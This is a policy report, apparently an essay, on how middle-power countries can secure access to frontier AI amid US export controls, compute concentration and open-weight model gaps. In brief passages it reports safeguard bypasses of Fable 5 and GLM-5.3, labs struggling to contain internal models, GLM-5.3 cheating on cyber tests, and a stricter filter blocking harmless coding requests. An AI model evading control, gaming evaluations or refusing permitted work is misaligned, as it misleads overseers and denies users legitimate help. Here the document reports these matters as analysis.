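# How governments without leading AI labs can keep access to frontier models, researchers and computing power

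## Which countries does this concern, and what could they lose?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies build nearly all of them, and their closest competitors are Chinese. Every other country is a customer, and writers on AI policy use the term "middle powers" for those with real economic or scientific weight but no leading AI lab. These are roughly the advanced and large emerging economies other than the United States and China.

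In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic, an American developer, to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models. It later lifted the restriction, but Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, saw the episode as a reminder that many countries can use the best models only while Washington lets them.

Many governments now say they want "sovereign AI", a loose label for giving a country control over the AI it depends on. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), from the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, ai@cam, defines it as a nation's capacity to develop, control and govern AI according to its own priorities. No country outside the two leading ones has that capacity in full, and the London think tank Chatham House considers complete autonomy out of reach for middle powers. Which parts of it a government can secure depends on how a model is built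 and how it reaches its users.

### How a frontier model reaches its users

Building a frontier model starts with researchers and engineers, who design it, choose and filter the data, and run many smaller experiments before their company commits to a large training run. A country can lose these people without anyone ordering it, if a foreign company offers them better pay or buys their lab. A government can also refuse visas to researchers its own labs want to hire from abroad.

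Both the experiments and the final training run need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand still exceeds supply, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Making a chip takes advanced processor circuits, memory, and a packaging step that joins them. A single Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) produces the chips that provide almost all of the computing power behind notable models (Stanford HAI, 2026). The foundry is a supply-chain chokepoint because AI development needs its chips and very few suppliers can make them. Governments intervene in the chip supply mainly through export controls, which are laws that require the state's permission before goods, software or technology can go to foreigners.

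The chips then need a building and a grid connection, and their owner is often not the AI developer. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic and OpenAI get almost all of their compute from cloud companies. A cloud company can therefore refuse a customer too, even one with plenty of money and talent.

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that training repeatedly adjusts, using enormous amounts of data, to improve its outputs. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help.

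A developer's power over its users depends on whether it releases the model's weights. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall those copies, though it can decline to publish the next version. The strongest American models are instead offered through hosted access, which means customers use them over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. The developer, or a government able to give it orders, can end that service.

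These losses would be felt at very different speeds. A country that can no longer buy chips can keep using the ones in its data centres for years, and the effects of losing researchers take even longer to show. Access to hosted models can end the same day. ai@cam contrasts AI services with physical manufacturing in this respect, because a foreign provider can interrupt an AI service remotely and immediately. Those affected would include hospital staff who use AI in diagnosis, banks that use it to detect fraud, and small firms that run their customer service on one platform. A provider can also hurt them by raising its prices or altering the system without warning.

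The harm from losing access to a frontier model depends on what else is available. Winter-Levy and co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, call the gap between the best models and open or cheaper alternatives the "frontier premium". If the premium is small, a bank that loses its American model can download another and pay some engineers to make the switch. If it is large, the bank has no comparable replacement, while its foreign competitors can still use the original model.

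### Three meanings of "control"

Politicians who promise control over AI may mean any of three things, and the policies that serve them are different.

One is ownership of the company. Owners appoint the managers, collect the profits and decide whether to sell. Governments defend domestic ownership through investment screening, in which the state reviews foreign purchases of domestic companies or assets and can impose conditions on a purchase, block it or undo it. But a large firm may not need to buy a start-up to get what it wants. In a licence-and-hire deal, it licenses the start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying its shares.

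Another is legal authority, the power to give the company binding orders. A state usually has it because the company's offices, staff or assets are on its territory. More than one state can have legal authority over the same company.

The last is being able to keep using the product. A customer with hosted access can do so only as long as the developer and its government allow it. Having the weights and enough chips lets a customer keep using the model indefinitely, though it will become outdated.

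A country can have legal authority over an AI lab without owning it or being assured of continued use of its models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law applies to it, but Google has owned it since 2014 and British users reach its models on Google's terms. Conversely, a French hospital that runs a downloaded Chinese model can keep using it indefinitely, although no one in France owns the developer or has legal authority over it.

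Throughout the AI industry, what a country's firms supply can differ from what is produced on its soil. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centres, and records which ones each country supplies through firms headquartered there and which it produces on its own territory. Switzerland supplies nine elements through its firms and produces one at home. Vietnam supplies one through its firms and produces four at home, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link by itself gives the government control.

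Policies differ in what they secure. A national champion is a domestic company that the state supports so that the country has its own supplier. It brings domestic ownership and legal authority, but it provides useful AI only if its models are good enough. Public compute, which the state pays for and allots to researchers, companies or public bodies, makes it easier to keep using open-weight models but gives the government no power over any lab.

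### Who has the labs, the chips and the researchers

There is no official list of leading labs, so the best available proxy is the computing power used to train models. The United States and China account for nearly all of the computing power used to train frontier models, according to the writer Dror Poleg's chart of data to August 2026 from Epoch AI's database of notable models. Where several countries took part in a model, the chart divides its computing power equally among them. The database covers only some models and does not measure everything a country spends on AI, but no plausible correction would bring a third country near the first two.

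For chips, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates each country's share of all AI compute acquired since 2022 from customs records and domestic production figures. Customs records are unusually useful here because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most chips cross a border to reach their users. The concentration is increasing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same research that the United States acquired 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% by number of chips but about 10% by computing power, since many of its chips are less powerful. China's share is also the least certain of these estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips were smuggled into China through 2025.

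Researchers are harder to count. The usual method is to count people with papers accepted at NeurIPS, perhaps the most prestigious AI conference, which rejects at least three-quarters of submissions. The country of an author's first degree serves as a rough proxy for country of origin, and the author's employer gives the country of work (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*). The newest study of this kind, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), covers 10,280 authors from the 2025 conference, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news summary. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the study's shares of researchers by place of work.

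| What is counted | United States | China | All other countries | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI compute acquired since 2022, by where the chips ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, by country of first degree | 13% | nearly 60% | just over 27% | 凤凰网 |
| NeurIPS 2025 authors, by country of work | 34.2% | 40.6% | 25.2% | The Information |

The last column, which shows the remainder in each row, is the one that matters for middle powers. The rest of the world employs about a quarter of these researchers, has less than a fifth of the chips, and trains almost none of the frontier models. The chip figure overstates what these countries own, because some of the chips belong to American cloud companies with data centres abroad. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

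The researcher rows also suggest that the rest of the world, taken together, employs nearly as many top authors as it trains, so its shortage of compute looks worse than its shortage of people. But The Economist, which ran its own analysis of the same conference, warns that Chinese academics need conference papers for promotion, while America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive labs, where they may publish less. A Canadian who joins such a lab and stops publishing drops out of the count, so the true loss may be larger. The figures are also imprecise, because The Economist found that 51% of authors took their first degree in China, while Carnegie found nearly 60%.

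### Why China is only a comparison

Like the middle powers, China faces American restrictions on the chips it can buy, but it doesn't share their main problem, a lack of companies that train models close to the frontier. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, a ranking of language models by relative performance, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by Fortune (2026). If the United States cut China off, China would still have its own labs, under its own law, and a weak domestic chip industry. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

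China is evidence of how much a country short of chips can achieve with talent, but it is a poor model for smaller countries. It awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, more than three times the American number, and no country of 20 or 60 million people can come close to that.

### What the main middle powers hold and lack

The Economist ranked countries by how many lead authors at NeurIPS 2025 work in each. The nine countries below together have 1,096, about three-fifths of the American total of 1,810.

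**The United Kingdom** (230 lead authors) has Google DeepMind, strong universities and a state body, the AI Security Institute, that tests frontier models. However, it is short of data centres and capital. According to Chatham House, private investment in AI was $4.5 billion in 2024, compared with $109.1 billion in the United States. In October 2026, the government's science advisers warned that the country could end up as merely a high-value customer for AI, according to *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026).

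**South Korea** has more lead authors (244) than any other country outside the top two. KAIST, a Korean technical university, rose from 15th to 3rd among research institutions in the Carnegie study, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026). The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Yet *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found no major AI computing site operating in the country.

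**Germany** (210) has researchers and industrial customers, but it builds data centres slowly. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy modelled the returns on data centres in different countries and ranked Germany last because projects there take longest. In their model, time matters more than energy prices. A one-year delay costs an American data centre more than doubling its electricity bill would.

**France** (103) has Mistral, the best-known European developer of language models, and is building a very large AI campus with an Abu Dhabi state fund and Nvidia. Its biggest planned sites will at best match what the industry leaders built years earlier. All of Europe's major known AI data centres together currently appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana.

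**The Netherlands** (37) has few top researchers and no leading lab, but it has ASML, the only company that sells the lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips. ASML is probably the clearest chokepoint any middle power holds.

**Japan** (76) takes part in many layers of the supply chain but supplies only a few elements in each, according to Liu and Turobov, and its policy documents focus on equipment. Like Germany and France, it was once a leader in scientific supercomputing but now has only a marginal share of AI computing clusters.

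**Canada** (140) can offer a cool climate, clean energy and fairly cheap electricity. It ranks fourth in the data-centre model and would pass the United States if American projects were delayed by a year. It has no leading lab to use its data centres.

**India** (28) trains many more researchers than it employs. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in 2019, 11% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had taken their first degree in India. The country has a $1.25 billion sovereign AI programme and a very large home market. It would rise from fifth to second in the data-centre model if it could build data centres a year faster.

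**The United Arab Emirates** (28) started almost from nothing. It founded an AI university in 2019, and *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) already lists it among the institutions outside China and the United States that stand out at NeurIPS. The country has cheap energy and state capital, and only the United States can build as fast. But its flagship data centre, Stargate UAE, relies on partnerships with the US government, Nvidia and OpenAI, and a long war in the region could slow construction.

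## How can another government cut off access to a frontier model?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that cut off every user worldwide from its strongest public model for almost three weeks. Commerce relied on export law, which until then had affected AI almost entirely through controls on chips. Lawyers disagree about whether that law covers the use of a model over the internet.

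### From the order to its reversal

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not sell it openly. The aim was to let these organisations repair their code before attackers had a comparable tool. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the countries. The EU's cybersecurity agency was also due to join, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

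A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a few vetted partners received it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg News saw a copy of the letter and reported on it in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), carried by News Times.

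The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic announced that day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was switching off both models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could not limit access to Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The security concern was that users might get around Fable's safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found one way to do so. The law professor Rozenshtein sets out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and the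 order disproportionate. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable had. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept Germans and Japanese from a capability they could have had by downloading a Chinese model.

Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and it let Anthropic's own foreign staff work with the model again. Fable 5 remained banned. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the list covered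 more than 100 organisations, all American.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still working with the government on access for foreign partners in the Mythos programme. Four weeks earlier, the company had selected institutions in allied countries for early access because an attack on them could be catastrophic.

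In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the US government that it would give official evaluators earlier access to important models and their safeguards, set aside staff and computing power for joint work, and share its threat reports before publishing them. Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. The restored model had a stricter safety filter, which blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Foreign customers had no part in negotiating the commitments or the filter.

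### How using a model can count as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. A company may need a licence to send a controlled item abroad, send it on from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. The rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use something, so an export need not involve a physical object.

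BIS usually controls an item by adding it to a public list. It can act more quickly by writing to a single company to say that the company now needs a licence for a particular item. This letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately and without public consultation, and BIS can keep it confidential. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

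Export controls also apply inside the United States. A company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a South Korean engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in a California office, the employer has made a deemed export to South Korea. The rule does not count American citizens or lawful permanent residents as "foreign persons", so a South Korean with a green card may read the same designs freely.

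The deemed-export rule makes sense for a model's weights, because whoever has the weights has the technology itself, and a foreign employee who can copy them could take them to their home country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a rule along these lines that the Biden administration wrote in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, so in June 2026 the control list had no entry for weights that Commerce could cite.

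A customer with hosted access never receives the weights, so, as Rozenshtein points out, a control on weights alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not its foreign customers. To cut off those customers, Commerce had to treat either the model's answers or the use of the model as an export.

The Commerce Department's earlier positions count against the idea that using a model is an export. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology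 is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, perhaps access does give away the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. It would therefore be odd to count a chatbot's answers as an export because someone might laboriously copy the model from them.

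A user does receive the model's answers, and an answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. But the argument is hard to apply to Lutnick's letter, which covered both models in full, including their answers about cooking and tax returns, and did not name any controlled item that the answers would help to make.

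Lutnick also cited two specific powers, neither of which fit the case well. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the statute's consultation process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July the head of BIS told a House committee that other agencies had not conducted a review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The other power covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick used it to restrict all non-Americans, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

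The critics seem to have the better argument on hosted access, but that made little difference in June. Anthropic obeyed within hours because disobedience could have been a crime. An American customer, Legion LegalTech, went to court on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A hospital or ministry that loses access to a model cannot wait for an American judge to decide whether the order was lawful.

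American officials have other legal routes. Treasury sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud services, although the statute behind them protects the free flow of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Congress could also give BIS the power it lacks. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The bill would let BIS control remote access to items as well as their export. Its sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips over the internet, but IAPS warns in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that it could also change how BIS treats remote access to AI models. The Senate had still not voted on the bill at the end of July, when the law firm Freshfields gave it a "meaningful chance" of passing in *Remote Access or Remote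 Possibility?* (2026).

### GPT-5.6 and limits by request

The US government may not need a legal order to cut off access to a frontier model. In late June, the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

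OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, each of which the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had expected to stagger the release but not to have officials approve every customer. OpenAI warned that such a process should not become permanent because it kept the best tools from users, "cyber defenders, and global partners". It kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions while the government did further testing, and then announced a general launch for 9 July.

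Officials insisted that OpenAI had been free to launch whenever it liked. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official says that "No such permission is required or granted". Trump's executive order of 2 June forbids compulsory licensing and sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers show new models to the government for up to 30 days before release. The officials may be right about the law, but OpenAI received the request within two weeks of the order to Anthropic and had good reason to think that refusing could bring a similar order.

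An informal request is in some ways harder for a foreign government to deal with than an export order. Anthropic's letter had a date, a text and a legal basis that a customer could challenge in court. If a delay is voluntary, a foreign customer has nothing to sue over and may not learn that Washington asked for it.

### Who objected

In June, much of the pressure on the US government came from Americans. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that security executives at companies such as Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom had signed an open letter arguing that the order disarmed Western defenders. The members of Congress asked whether comparable models, including open-weight ones, were still in unrestricted use. An American firm with employees in Canada filed the lawsuit.

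The withdrawal also deprived allies of a tool, and Axios described countries whose cyber capabilities it had "stunted". The European Commission responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The complaint was mild, and nothing in the record links it to the decision to lift the controls.

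American customers had a particular reason to object because they had lost the models too. If a developer had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have complied with the same letter by cutting off only foreigners, and most Americans would hardly have noticed. Companies may now be building that ability. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to identify which of their users were foreign nationals and check whether those users could reach the restricted models, even indirectly through other software. If developers and their customers follow such advice, the next order could be narrower and meet much less resistance in the United States.

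### Hosted access, domestic data centres and downloaded weights

When a government orders access to a model cut off, how much a user loses depends mostly on who holds the weights and which country's orders that holder must obey. The location of the computers matters less.

| How the user gets the model | On the day of the order | What the user can still do | What the user loses later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
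| Hosted access | The developer ends the service | Switch to models outside the order | All use of the model until the government relents |
| A domestic data centre that an American company runs | The American company ends the service there too | Switch to models outside the order | All use of the model until the government relents |
| A licensed copy of the weights that a local operator runs | The computers keep running, with some legal risk to the operator | Go on using the copy | Updates, repairs and the developer's support |
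| Downloaded open weights | Nothing changes | Go on using the copy and adapt it | New versions, if the order stops their release |

With hosted access, the damage from a cutoff depends on how deeply users have built the model into their work. Some business software switches to a developer's newest model automatically, and Greenberg Traurig singled out companies with such software as especially exposed. A firm that had stayed on an older Claude model would have noticed no disruption from the June order. The order was a mild case because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic could offer them its previous model. An order against a model that a health service had used for a year, or against all of a developer's models at once, would do far more harm.

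Hosting Fable 5 in data centres on a country's own soil would not have protected access to it, although governments often want AI services hosted this way and it helps to keep sensitive data under domestic law. A German company using the model through an American cloud provider's data centre in Frankfurt would still have been a foreign person, and Lutnick's letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from the United States. Anthropic shut the models down everywhere. When it restored Fable 5, it started with its own services and promised to bring back access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "as quickly as possible", so the Frankfurt customer might also have waited longer.

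A local operator that holds a copy of the weights is harder to cut off, because no one in Washington can delete or disable the copy unless the developer has built in a way to do so. But American export rules follow an item abroad. Passing the weights to another organisation in the same country could need a licence, and so could giving an employee from a third country access to them. An operator with business in the United States would have to take the threat of penalties seriously. A contract might promise the operator compensation, but it cannot commit the developer to disobeying its own government. Foreign customers do not normally receive the weights of the strongest American models.

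Open-weight models give users the most protection against a cutoff. US export regulations generally exempt software that is already widely published, and the 2025 rule on weights applied only to closed models. Even if the US government changed the law, it could only stop American developers from publishing new versions, and copies already downloaded would still work.

### Models and findings that are not for sale

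A country can also lack a frontier model because its developer has decided not to sell it. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a successor to the model in the June order, only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A foreign hospital can apply for access to that model, but no outsider can apply for the models that labs keep to themselves.

Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that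 keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

If the labs keep their best models internal, hosted access will no longer include the frontier models. The labs could use those models for their own research and sell weaker ones abroad. No government would have ordered the cutoff, so there would be no order to reverse. Foreign governments might also find it hard to tell how far behind they were, since they could not test the internal models.

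Labs can withhold a model's discoveries as well as the model itself. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and state secrets, and told the US government about them. They announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) that they had restricted access to the findings. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. According to a summary on the news site Digg, the New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause.

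There are good reasons to keep such findings from attackers. But banks and ministries all over the world rely on cryptography, and a government without the findings cannot check for itself which of its systems are exposed. It depends on the companies or Washington to warn it in time. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

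## Does a country need the best model, or will a cheaper one do?

Much of the dispute over AI policy in middle powers depends on how well they could manage with the second-best model. If a model some months behind the frontier can do nearly everything a country needs, its government can download one and spend its money on chips and on getting people to use the model, and an American cutoff would be only a nuisance. If such a model isn't good enough, the government has to bargain for the best models or try to build its own.

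### The case for needing the best

*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues for frontier access. It starts by arguing that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, are infrastructure like electricity, and that a country without them will fall behind. But it concedes that this only shows a country needs good models, not that it needs the best ones.

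The next premise is that in some fields a country's ability matters only relative to a rival's. The essay names national security, where a small gap gives an adversary something to exploit, and markets in which the leading firm takes most of the business. For the argument to work, leads in these fields must also last or grow, and the alternatives to American models must be too weak or too unreliable. If all of this is true, a country without frontier access loses contests it could otherwise have won.

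The evidence that a country needs the best model is strongest for cyberattack. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in a post, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later the Chinese company Zhipu AI had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, that could also build complete attacks on its own. Its safeguards failed against simple tricks in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but the timing supports its point that early access was valuable because it let defenders find vulnerabilities before a model with this ability was openly available. The policy writer Anton Leicht concludes that middle powers' safety from AI-powered threats depends on access to the best foreign defensive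 tools.

For research, the argument is that scientists with a better model finish first, publish or patent first, and start the next project sooner. That is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Biologists widely use language models for literature review, writing and coding, and a model from six months ago can probably do much of that.

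*Against Comparative Advantage* predicts that access to frontier models will be decisive only in industries where a small lead compounds quickly. It accepts that adoption matters too, and it does not estimate how much of an economy those industries make up.

### The case for good enough

Siddharth Yadav of the think tank ORF Middle East argues that once a model reliably does the task a company needs done, extra ability is worth little. Yadav holds that Chinese open-weight models are already reliable enough for most business work, so companies choose on price. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, priced its V4 models at about a seventh of the cost of Claude Opus 4.7.

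Customers seem to be acting on this. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models' share of weekly use rose from under 2% in October 2024 to over 45% in April 2026. That overstates their share of the whole market, because OpenRouter suits people who shop around on price and its figures leave out customers who contract directly with a company such as OpenAI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. According to the paper, no one did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rise to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

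Not everyone who wants governments to concentrate on adoption thinks an older model is enough. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that middle powers can still lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, and it includes the terms of access among the problems they must solve.

The two cases conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one is about contests and the other is about tasks whose results don't depend on which models others use. A hospital's discharge letters stay just as good when a foreign hospital buys a better model, but a bank's defences become less effective when its attackers get one. The remaining disagreement is over how much of the economy resembles the bank's situation, and whether a model that is good enough now will remain so. For example, a software firm may be content with its coding model until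 a competitor with a better one delivers in half the time.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. They find the first closed model to reach an open model's score and count the months between the two releases.

The best open-weight models from January to May 2026 trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its other estimates, including one from a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate index of cyber skills to assess GLM-5.3. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates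 the gap independently, using a rival general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Governments run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. Breaking into one network took 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated DeepSeek V4.

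| What the test covers | Date (2026) | Open-weight models | Lag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General ability, Epoch AI's index | January to May | The best at each time | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | June | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| CAISI's evaluation | Spring | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months | ORF Middle East |
| Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
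| Visual and spatial reasoning | September | The best available | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, Epoch AI's index | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Open models' lag has grown slightly in general capability but shrunk in cyber skills. Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to slightly more in May 2026. On cyber skills, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, which open models have since narrowed.

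In the newest result, from 8 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as June's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, published the model's weights in November. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on one network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to tell the two apart. Neither model could break into the hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both did.

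### What the measurements miss

A lag in months shows how old an open model's abilities are, but not how much better the best model is today. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, a level GPT-5.4 had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. In a joint British and American cyber test in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), so a model a few months behind can evidently score less than half as high as the leaders.

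The lag between open models and the frontier matters more as progress speeds up. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026. By October, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166, behind two other models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and in November Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. The top score rose by about 9 points in eight and a half months, then by about 15 in less than seven. If open models stay four months behind while the frontier moves at the later pace, the gap in ability will grow even though the lag stays the same.

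Raw scores can also mislead. Epoch AI's range of uncertainty is 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, an open model from April, and 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5, so a difference of a few points may mean little. An average also hides uneven skills, as the longer lag in visual reasoning suggests. And a correct answer doesn't always show ability. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model got some of its correct answers by cheating when the company Irregular tested it on cyber tasks.

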